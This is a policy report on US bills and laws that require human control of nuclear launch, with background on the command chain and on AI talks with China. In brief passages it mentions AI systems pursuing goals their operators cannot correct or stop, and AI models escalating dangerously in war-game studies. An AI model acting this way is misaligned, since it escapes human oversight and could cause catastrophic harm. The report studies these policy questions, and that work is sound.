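# Nuclear Human-Control Rules and Frontier AI Talks with China: Which Can Last in Washington?

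## What are the two agendas, and what tools does Washington have for each?

Human control of nuclear launch is the rule that a person, not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. Members of Congress from both parties have backed measures that put this rule into US law. Frontier AI talks are official discussions between the United States and China about risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critics in Washington say these talks help a rival.

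Both agendas aim to keep a powerful technology from causing a disaster that neither Washington nor Beijing wants. They depend on different tools, and the choice of tool affects how likely a policy is to stay in force after the presidency or the majority in Congress changes hands.

### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the US military to use a nuclear weapon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the think tank Federation of American Scientists, dates this policy to 1948, when the National Security Council reserved the decision for the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither generals nor legislators can overrule the order. Officers must still refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to consultation and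 a changed order than to a refusal.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, carry the president's orders and operate nuclear forces. Some estimates put the hardware at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Nuclear war planning starts years before any crisis. According to Knight-Boyle, the president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and planners match weapons to targets. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces, keeps the resulting plans up to date. The plans become a list of strike options in a "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase wherever the president goes.

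If an adversary fired missiles, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to STRATCOM, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado and the Pentagon's command center. Within minutes, warning teams would report how confident they were that an attack was under way. Radars could confirm missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, giving the teams a second source based on different physics. Meanwhile, officers would bring people of increasing seniority into an emergency conference, ending with the president. The STRATCOM commander would probably explain the options to the president.

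The president could choose an option, ask for a new one, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a personal card, which proves identity but does not unlock anything. The Pentagon center then encodes the order in a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and could send it within a minute. Launch crews check the message's codes against those in their own safes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the order and submarine missiles about fifteen, and they cannot be recalled after launch.

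The launch process is designed for short warning times. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about 15, so some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A president who started the process without an incoming attack would not face that deadline, and officers would have time to ask the reason for the order.

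AI could enter this chain at four points:

- **Warning.** Software could sort satellite and radar data and estimate whether an attack is real.
- **Options.** It could draft or rank strikes, especially when nothing in the black book fits. STRATCOM's planners can build a small new option fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons.
- **Messages.** It could route and authenticate traffic between the president, the Pentagon and the crews.
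- **Execution.** It could replace the crews who turn the keys and fire when a valid order arrives or, in the extreme case, with no order at all.

Only a system that fires without an order removes the human decision entirely. But a president with under ten minutes to decide has little information beyond the warning assessment and the menu of options, so a mistake in either could determine the decision even with a person formally in charge. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Better sorting of data might catch such an error sooner, or it might lead people to trust a wrong answer too much. The military wants some of this help. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human "in the loop".

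### Frontier AI and the risks two rivals share

Developers train general-purpose AI models on very large amounts of text, code and other data. These models can write software, analyze documents or work through long tasks with little supervision, so the same model can serve a chemist, a bank or an army. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time, and a model that is frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Companies in both the United States and China build advanced models, so talks between these two governments could matter more than talks between most others.

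The usual agenda for such talks covers three risks. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. Misuse means that people use a model to do harm, such as helping to design a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Accidents are unintended failures. Diplomats worry most about military accidents, in which an AI system mistakes an exercise for an attack or behaves in a way that the other side takes for a deliberate move.

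These count as shared risks because pathogens and malicious code can cross borders, and either country's mistake could harm the other. Talks might let officials warn each other of incidents, compare testing methods or agree on uses that both will avoid. They are not a way to settle who leads in AI. Washington competes for that lead by other means, including export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China.

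The two agendas overlap on human control of nuclear launch, which can be a subject for diplomacy as well as a domestic rule. The Biden administration sought to discuss the need for a human in the loop with other nuclear-armed states.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or joint statement | The president or senior officials, with a foreign government if joint | Either government, by ceasing to honor it |
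| Department directive | The head of a department, such as the defense secretary | That official, a successor or the president |
| Executive order | The president | The same or a later president; Congress, where the order uses power that Congress delegated |
| Sense of Congress | Both chambers, in a resolution or inside a law | Congress, though anyone may disregard it |
| Statement of policy | Congress and the president, in a law | Congress and the president, in a new law |
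| Statutory prohibition | Congress and the president, in a law | A new law, or an expiry date in the old one |
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | In modern practice the president, though the law is unsettled |

A law can also pass over a president's veto with two-thirds of both chambers.

The president can act quickly without Congress, but the results are easily reversed. A joint statement with another country is usually a "political commitment", the term the Congressional Research Service uses in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, and is not binding under domestic or international law. An executive order can have the force of law if it draws on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) stresses that such orders are impermanent. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each reversed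 a predecessor's order on the same point of labor policy within weeks of taking office. Department policy is about as easy to reverse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, a new president can change it rapidly but cannot repeal a statute alone.

A sense of Congress provision has no legal force, even when it is part of a law. An executive order has more legal effect because agencies must obey it, and a sense of Congress ranks higher here only because a president cannot revoke it. Foreign governments nevertheless study these nonbinding provisions for shifts in US priorities, and agencies treat them as early notice of a possible change in the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016).

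A statement of policy goes further by declaring what US policy is. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* explains that courts use it as evidence of what Congress meant but rarely find new duties in it. Such a statement gains force when Congress also orders an agency to act in line with it. Congress did so for transport regulation in 1940, and the Supreme Court later judged a commission's decisions against the declared policy.

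The notes to the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal law, place a statement of policy close to a real prohibition. In December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". In 2017, it told the defense secretary that he "may not procure or obtain" systems for nuclear missions that depend on equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The 2017 clause specifies an official, an act and a starting date, but it lets the secretary waive the ban case by case for a single year after certifying to Congress that safeguards are in place.

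Some prohibitions last longer than others. Starting in fiscal year 2017, Congress barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, through a clause it had to renew each year. In December 2025 it wrote the minimum into permanent law. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* points out that Congress must now act to remove the rule rather than to keep it.

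A president may also deny that Congress had the power to impose a ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* calls it an "unresolved question" whether Congress can limit the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. A similar dispute arose over the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over member countries. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any US withdrawal. President Trump announced withdrawal in 2020 without giving that notice, and Justice Department lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

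Treaties come last on the ladder because they are the hardest to make. The executive branch negotiates arms control agreements, and the Senate considers whether to consent to treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Treaties are easier to leave, because over the twentieth century presidents came to end them routinely on their own. CNAS's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the Trump administration announced its exit from more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including a climate treaty that the Senate had approved. Congress has barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO on their own, but no controlling precedent settles whether that ban would hold. An ordinary statute may therefore be harder for a president to undo than a treaty.

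### The annual defense bill

Most of the nuclear clauses above come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes each year. It authorizes military spending and sets rules for the armed forces, while separate laws supply the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the NDAA's yearly path, which begins with the president's budget request, usually in February. The House and Senate armed services committees hold hearings, and each writes its own bill in "markup," where members debate and vote on amendments. Both bills then go to the floor. The House has sometimes allowed hundreds of amendments and approved many in batches. The Senate may need 60 of its 100 members to cut off debate.

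Negotiators, drawn mainly from the two committees, then settle the differences. Each chamber votes on their compromise as a whole. It usually comes as a conference report, which neither chamber can amend. Congress aims to finish by October 1, the start of the fiscal year, because many of the act's authorities expire then. It often misses that date, and the last three acts became law in December.

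Even so, Congress has enacted an NDAA for 65 fiscal years in a row, through fiscal 2026, despite bitter disputes. In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill after politically charged debates over the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

Because of that record, members try to attach pet projects to the NDAA, which they regard as "must-pass", according to *What is the NDAA and why should you care about it?*, a guide from the advocacy group Concerned Veterans for America. A small bill on its own needs a committee's attention, scarce time on the Senate floor and often 60 votes. The same text needs only to get into one chamber's version of the NDAA and satisfy the negotiators. After that, a member who dislikes it would have to vote against the whole defense bill. The negotiators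 can also drop a clause with little notice. The 2026 act left out a Senate provision that would have set a date for the Air Force's new Sentinel missile to enter service.

Committee jurisdiction favors the nuclear rule. The armed services committees have jurisdiction over nuclear forces, and each has a subcommittee for them. The House Armed Services Committee typically requires a waiver letter from another committee's chair before a member can offer an amendment on that committee's subject. An amendment about diplomacy with China could well need a waiver from the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

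### Who has to agree

A rule requiring human control of nuclear launch binds the US government and needs no foreign partner. Congress can write it, the president can sign it and the Pentagon can carry it out. But an American law does not constrain Russian or Chinese systems.

Frontier AI talks need Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing can refuse to meet, send junior officials or walk away. The president runs the American side. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has recognized a presidential power "to speak or listen as a representative of the nation", which Congress does not appear to share. Congress can urge talks, demand reports on them or withhold money, but ordering the president to tell a foreign government something specific would invite a constitutional dispute. Supporters of the nuclear rule can therefore go straight to a statute, while supporters of talks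 must usually begin with a meeting or joint statement, which can lead to a binding agreement only if both governments want one.

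## What would the measures on AI and nuclear launch forbid?

Congress has enacted at least one clause on AI and nuclear launch, a December 2024 statement of policy that does not ban anything. Since 2023, senators have introduced at least five bills that would impose a ban, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote one into its draft NDAA for fiscal 2027. All of these measures are meant to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, but some cover the choice of targets, some the decision to launch and some the carrying out of the order.

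Four imaginary systems help to show what each text would change:

- Warning software estimates how likely it is that an attack is real.
- Target-ranking software puts possible targets in order for officers who are planning a strike.
- Launch-recommendation software advises the president to fire and proposes an option, which the president approves within a minute.
- An automatic launcher fires when it loses contact with national leaders.

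### The 2023 bill

The earliest of the five is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. It would bar the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban would cover money for any fiscal year, so Congress would not have to renew it, and the bill includes no waiver.

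The bill takes its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The term covers a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The bill uses the definition in force on the day of enactment, so a later defense secretary could not narrow the ban by rewriting the directive. It defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use.

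The spending ban depends on whether a system is autonomous and never mentions AI, although the bill's title does. An automatic launcher built from simple switches and timers would violate the ban as clearly as one running a modern AI model. Warning software would be allowed because it is not a weapon and does not select targets. Target-ranking software would probably be lawful too, as long as officers made the choice. Launch-recommendation software is a harder case. The president would control whether and when to fire, but the definition sets no minimum for the time or information that control requires, so a one-minute approval would probably be enough.

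The bill's findings, which explain its purpose but create no duties, are broader. They cite the law of war, the likely deaths of millions in a large nuclear war, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic that robots lack compassion and judgment. They also cite the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. A national commission on AI had recommended that the United States affirm that only people can authorize nuclear use, and seek the same promise from Russia and China.

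The bill would codify only part of the 2022 review, although the news site ExecutiveGov reported that it would codify the review. Its spending ban does not cover the warning and analysis that "inform" a decision. The bill also includes a sense of Congress that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This is the broadest statement in the bill, but it has no legal force.

The bill did not pass. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

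### The clause already in law

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. One part, a sense of Congress, is mostly favorable to AI. It lists three opportunities: better security for strategic communications and early-warning networks, more efficient planning that lowers the risk of collateral damage, and better models of how stockpiled weapons would work. It also calls for "particular care" to keep AI from making the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

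The second part is the statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists three ways AI could do so: by affecting how weapons function, by affecting how crews check that a message comes from their commanders, or by weakening the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

A positive action is most naturally something a person actively does, such as turning a key, so failing to object would not count. A system that fired unless someone stopped it would therefore violate the policy. But the phrase applies to what happens after the president has decided, not to how much of that decision came from software. Software that recommended a launch would comply as long as officers still sent the order and crews still turned their keys.

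Even a system that launched nuclear weapons automatically would conflict only with a declared policy. The clause uses "should" and doesn't instruct any official, restrict any funding or define any of its terms. AGORA's summary overstates the clause by describing it as a requirement. The notes to the U.S. Code print only the statement of policy, so they include the caution about AI but omit the list of opportunities.

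The fiscal 2024 and 2026 defense laws seem to add nothing on AI and nuclear launch. The same notes include a fiscal 2024 clause on nuclear cooperation between Russia and China, but no clause on AI from that year. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the fiscal 2026 law's notable nuclear provisions covers missiles, bombers and new warheads, and mentions no rule on AI and launch.

Such a review could miss a ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill also covers the nuclear provisions but doesn't mention the launch ban, which is in the bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) is better evidence that no ban was already law, because it describes the ban as something lawmakers had been seeking since 2023.

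### Four bills from 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin's March 2026 bill, S. 4113, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill would also restrict domestic surveillance and the use of lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment.

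The bill allows waivers only for its rule on lethal autonomous weapons, not for the nuclear ban. The defense secretary could waive that rule for a specific system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The secretary would have to certify that national security circumstances were extraordinary and that the system made errors no more often than trained human operators would.

The ban's wording does not quite match its stated purpose. Senator Slotkin's office says in its one-page *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". But the ban refers to executing a launch, which comes after the decision. If software somehow made the decision and human crews carried it out, a strict reader might conclude that no AI had executed the launch.

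Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute a launch or detonation. It would further bar the use of AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", which the Arms Control Association describes as a ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

Target-ranking software would probably fall under the Gillibrand ban. The Pentagon could argue that the software only ranks targets and an officer selects them, because the bill's general policy lets AI support "prioritization" and "recommendations", and another clause treats target recommendation as a separate activity. But a tool that puts targets in order is surely used "for the selection" of targets, and courts tend to give a specific ban priority over a general policy.

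Gillibrand's bill would also put conditions on systems it allows. Its definition of "high-consequence" AI mentions uses related to nuclear command and control, so warning software would probably qualify. An official ranking no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the software in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would need to test it realistically, review its legality, record its known weaknesses and prepare a fallback. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first use.

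A separate clause bans developing, buying or using most autonomous weapons, whether or not the weapons use AI. The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve a particular autonomous weapon for three years at a time. That approval would lift only this ban, so a launcher that used AI would still be illegal.

On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act. Its nuclear clause, quoted in The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026), prohibits uses of AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of removing a human from the chain of decisions. The clause applies to actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

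Schiff's clause is close to the language of the 2022 review and covers earlier steps in the process than the other bans. The Pentagon could use warning software to help the officers who judge whether an attack is real, but not to replace them. The same limit would apply to target-ranking software if ranking targets counts as critical to the president's decision. Software that makes launch recommendations would probably be lawful, because a person remains in the chain. The word "outcome" leaves some room for dispute, since a critic could argue that a president who approves whatever appears on the screen is no longer really part of the chain.

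On June 8, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed also introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would add a permanent section to Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, barring the defense secretary from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The bill defines autonomy broadly enough to include simple automatic systems, so the ban would cover an automatic launcher even if it didn't use AI.

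The Coons–Reed ban begins "except as may be provided in another statute". This weakens the ban only slightly, since Congress can always change one law with another, but it makes exceptions easier to create because a clause in a later law could allow a use of AI without amending this section. The bill exempts ten kinds of system, including mines and some defensive weapons, from its policy and review process, but not from the nuclear ban. Its one waiver concerns updated legal reviews and does not affect the ban.

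The phrase "for the decision" is the main ambiguity in the Coons–Reed text. It could mean that AI may not make the decision, or that the Pentagon may not use AI to help make it. Only the second reading would ban software that recommends whether to launch. The first reading fits the rest of the bill better, because the bill's stated policy is to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy under human oversight. The second could also ban warning software, and nothing in the bill suggests its sponsors wanted that.

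### Deciding and executing

The 2026 bills leave different gaps because some ban AI from executing a launch and others ban it from deciding on one. For example, Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills would forbid the Pentagon from replacing its launch crews with an AI system that fired whenever it received a valid order from the president. The Coons–Reed nuclear ban probably would not, because the president would still make the decision, although the bill's general requirements for human judgment might still apply.

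If AI made the decision to launch and people carried it out, the Coons–Reed bill would clearly forbid it, while Slotkin's might not. Gillibrand's bill partly covers this case through a separate policy that AI may not "substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions about the use of force. Schiff's clause is the only one of the four nuclear bans that covers both the decision to launch and its execution.

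The automatic launcher exposes a similar weakness, because the Pentagon might argue that the president made the decision in advance by switching it on. That argument is strained, since the machine would still determine whether the conditions for firing had been met. A ban on AI executing a launch would forbid the launcher even if the argument were accepted.

All of these texts restrict federal spending, the Pentagon or the defense secretary, and none directly tells the president how to decide. That may help them avoid part of the unresolved dispute over whether Congress can limit the president's power to launch. They would still affect a president, because the Pentagon operates the systems a president would use.

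### The committee's text and the House version

The Senate committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, S. 4784, on June 10. The draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association, which quotes the draft's ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The added word "detonation" could matter for bombs dropped from aircraft, which are not launched in the ordinary sense. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, so software that ranks targets would remain lawful.

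Much of the committee's text concerns autonomous weapons and military AI in general. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and build a database of failures and near misses. Its operational testing office would have to check that systems work under realistic conditions. But this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

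The AI clauses are separate from the nuclear ones. In the text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), provisions on nuclear missiles start at section 1511 and those on AI and autonomous weapons at section 1641. Section 1647 has the same heading as the main section of the Coons–Reed bill.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This includes software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. The provision does not single out nuclear weapons and would not ban any system, and the Pentagon could later loosen the guidelines.

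Neither version was final by the autumn. A July vote to move the Senate bill toward debate failed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October the think tank Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong limits. Negotiators can reword or drop the launch ban until both chambers agree on a final text.

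The table applies each text to the four systems. "Allows" means only that the text does not forbid the system.

| Text | Legal force | Warning software | Target-ranking software | Launch recommendation approved in a minute | Automatic launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Spending ban; never passed | Allows | Allows if people choose | Probably allows | Forbids |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Statement of policy; in law | Allows | Allows | Allows | Against policy, but no ban |
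| Slotkin bill | Ban; proposed | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids if it uses AI |
| Gillibrand bill | Ban; proposed | Allows, probably after review | Probably forbids | Allows with conditions, unless AI also selects the targets | Forbids |
| Schiff bill | Ban; proposed | Allows if people stay in the chain | Allows if people stay in the chain | Probably allows | Forbids if it uses AI |
| Coons–Reed bill | Ban; proposed | Allows | Allows | Probably allows, but unclear | Forbids |
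| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text | Ban; proposed | Allows | Allows | Probably allows, but unclear | Forbids |
| House committee's fiscal 2027 provision | Order to write guidelines; proposed | Guidelines may apply | Guidelines apply | Guidelines apply | No new ban |

Most of the nuclear bans apply only to using a system. Read literally, they would let the Pentagon design and test an automatic launcher as long as it never put the launcher into service. Gillibrand's separate clause on autonomous weapons is the main exception.

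### Influence on the person who decides

Critics can object that these rules protect human control over the final launch decision but neglect the steps before it. In a hypothetical case, warning software reports a 95 percent chance of an incoming attack, and the officers on duty pass that figure on without being able to see how the software reached it. Launch-recommendation software then ranks one option first, and the president, with only minutes left, approves it. Most of the texts would treat the launch as lawful because a person made the decision, even if the warning was false.

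Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, raised a related problem when he discussed the House provision with Air & Space Forces Magazine. In ordinary planning, people with different expertise check one another's work. AI may weigh the same factors, but Clark said it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. He was talking about conventional strikes, such as those in the war with Iran, where planners usually have more time than a president would during a missile attack. The Debrief also mentions studies in which AI models escalated dangerously in war games, a reason to worry about AI launch recommendations in particular.

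The objection is correct that the bans are limited, but a rule against all AI influence would be hard to write. When the president has only minutes to respond, a report that an attack is 95 percent likely is close to a recommendation, so a ban on recommendations alone would miss much of the problem. A ban that also covered warning software would leave officers to rely on older computers and their own judgment, which produced false alarms during the Cold War. Whether AI makes a mistaken launch more or less likely depends on how well a particular system works and how much people trust it. Testing and training can address both better than a ban can.

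Gillibrand's bill goes furthest in this direction. For each high-consequence system, the Pentagon would have to identify an accountable person or chain of people. Those people would need training in how the system fails, access to the information behind its important outputs, and a practical ability to override it. They would also need a procedure for passing doubts to others for review. These conditions would give the officers in the example a better chance of catching the error. However, the bill requires access to the underlying information only "to the extent technically feasible", and current AI models may not allow much access. It also sets no minimum time for a decision, and no law could extend the time available before an incoming missile arrives.

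The Coons–Reed bill relies on testing and review, but it may exempt warning software by accident. Its review process covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, but its list of exemptions includes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which describes warning software. The sentence introducing the list refers only to autonomous weapons, which is inconsistent with exempting systems that are not weapons. If Congress wants independent testing of warning software, it should make that explicit.

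### Why the drafters left room for AI

The sponsors considered warning and decision support, and they wanted the military to use AI for much of this work. Senator Slotkin's office argues that the Pentagon must adopt AI "at speed and at scale" to remain the world's most powerful military, and cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in support. Section 1638 gives more specific reasons in its list of opportunities, which refers to the security of early-warning networks but does not endorse software that judges whether an attack is real. Gillibrand's bill expressly permits AI to support analysis and recommendations. Schiff, introducing the HALO Act, said there were "good reasons to use AI technology to advance our national security".

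Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in planning and targeting calls for oversight by Congress. But he warned that lawmakers might be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. A narrow ban on launch decisions carries less of this risk because its supporters do not expect to relax it.

Slotkin's argument for human control of nuclear launch does not depend on how well AI performs. Her office writes that militaries must keep some decisions under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Both bills allow exceptions based partly on performance for conventional weapons, but neither does for nuclear launch. Slotkin's waiver for autonomous weapons depends partly on a comparison with human error rates. The Coons–Reed bill lets the secretary exempt a weapon that people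 do not continuously monitor if it proves safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days.

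## How broad is the support in Congress for these measures?

Both parties have supported human control of nuclear launch, but Democrats have mostly led the effort. Five House Republicans signed the 2023 bill, while Democrats lead all four 2026 Senate bills. The best evidence of wider Republican support came on June 10, 2026, when the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft NDAA with a launch ban based on a bill by two Democrats. Neither chamber seems to have held a recorded vote on a launch ban by itself, so the evidence consists of sponsor lists, votes on much larger bills and members' statements.

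### Who signed the bills

Democrats Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the 2023 bill in the House with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Senate version. His cosponsors were Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and independent Bernie Sanders, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023).

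The House bill later grew to 26 sponsors, 21 Democrats and five Republicans (BillTrack50, 2023). The Republicans who joined Buck were Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Marc Molinaro of New York, Alex Mooney of West Virginia and Zach Nunn of Iowa. The Democrats included Rashida Tlaib and Ilhan Omar, from the party's left, and the military veterans Chrissy Houlahan and Seth Moulton. The Senate version never gained a Republican cosponsor.

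The 26 sponsors made up about 6 percent of the House, and five of them were Republicans, out of more than 200 in the chamber. Most members never sign most bills, so the short list does not prove opposition, but it is weak evidence that the bill is bipartisan.

| Measure | Democrats and independents | Republicans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 House bill | 21 | 5 | Died in committee |
| 2023 Senate bill | 4 | 0 | Died in committee |
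| Lieu amendment to the fiscal 2024 NDAA | 5 | 2 | Apparently not in the final law |
| Slotkin bill, 2026 | 1 | 0 | Not enacted |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | 1 | 0 | Not enacted; Senate committee left out its targeting ban |
| Schiff bill, 2026 | 1 | 0 | Not enacted |
| Coons–Reed bill, 2026 | 2 | 0 | Senate committee used most of it in its NDAA draft |

The 2026 rows count only lead sponsors, and the Lieu amendment row counts Lieu and the supporters named in a news report.

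Neither version of the 2023 bill got a vote. The House sent its version to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no action after that. Both versions expired when the congressional term ended on January 3, 2025. Republican resistance cannot fully explain this, because Markey's bill also failed to advance in the Senate, which Democrats controlled during that term.

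The sponsors do not seem to have reintroduced the bill in the next Congress. By then three of the bill's five Republican supporters, Buck, Molinaro and Mooney, had left the House. Adam Schiff, a House cosponsor in 2023, moved to the Senate and wrote his own bill.

Buck gave the fullest Republican argument for a ban. He accepted that military AI could be appropriate for national security, but said that using it to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command was "reckless, dangerous, and should be prohibited". He wanted "human beings, not machines" to have the final say over the most sensitive military decisions. Markey made much the same case, so the bill's sponsors in both parties could support it for the same reasons.

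Government Executive's report also quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, saying "there is nothing partisan about this issue". Warner was talking about AI security and regulation in general, so his remark is not evidence about the nuclear bill.

### From a failed amendment to a law

Lieu also tried to add the rule to the fiscal 2024 NDAA. Fox News reporter Pete Kasperowicz wrote in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* that Ciscomani and Nunn supported the amendment, along with the Democrats Beyer, Houlahan, Moulton and Tlaib. All six had also sponsored the 2023 bill, so the amendment did not show that support was spreading.

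Kasperowicz reported that senior military leaders believed they already followed the principle, based on a conversation with AI advisers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The advisers wanted AI to assess data and offer options faster, with people making the final tactical decisions. Central Command does not control the nuclear arsenal, but the advisers' view is an early sign that the military did not see such a rule as a burden.

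The fiscal 2024 law appears to contain no clause on AI and nuclear launch, so Lieu's amendment seems to have failed between the House and the final text. A year later Congress enacted section 1638, the statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "helped develop key aspects" of the section with staff of the Senate and House armed services committees. It also says it led a coalition of former defense officials, former National Security Council staff, arms control experts and AI safety researchers. Encode has an obvious interest in claiming influence, and it does not say which words it contributed or which chamber's bill first included them.

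Encode names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs of California as "congressional champions" of section 1638. All three are Democrats, although the group describes the measure as "bipartisan-passed". Members of both parties did vote for the defense law, and Republicans ran the House at the time, so their negotiators had to accept the clause or at least not fight it. But a member could vote for the law because of a military pay raise or a shipbuilding program without having read the section.

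The group also overstates the result. Its announcement describes the section as "ensuring" that final authorization stays under human control, but both parties had accepted only a statement of policy, not the ban Lieu and Markey had sought.

Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), worked on the fiscal 2026 law and celebrated five AI provisions in it, none of them about nuclear launch. One creates a Pentagon team to set requirements for assessing AI models. Another creates a committee of senior officials to study how advanced AI might develop, including progress by rivals, and report to Congress by the start of 2027. ARI says it helped shape both chambers' versions of the committee provision and "helped ensure" that the assessment team survived the final negotiations.

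These claims also come from an interested group, but they suggest that a Republican-controlled Congress was willing to put oversight of military AI into law, at least when the provisions also helped the Pentagon adopt the technology. ARI's account of the assessment team also shows that advocates keep working after a committee has approved their text because they expect negotiators to drop some provisions.

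### The 2026 dispute over military AI

The nuclear bans came up again in 2026 as part of a larger argument about how far the Pentagon should go with AI. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

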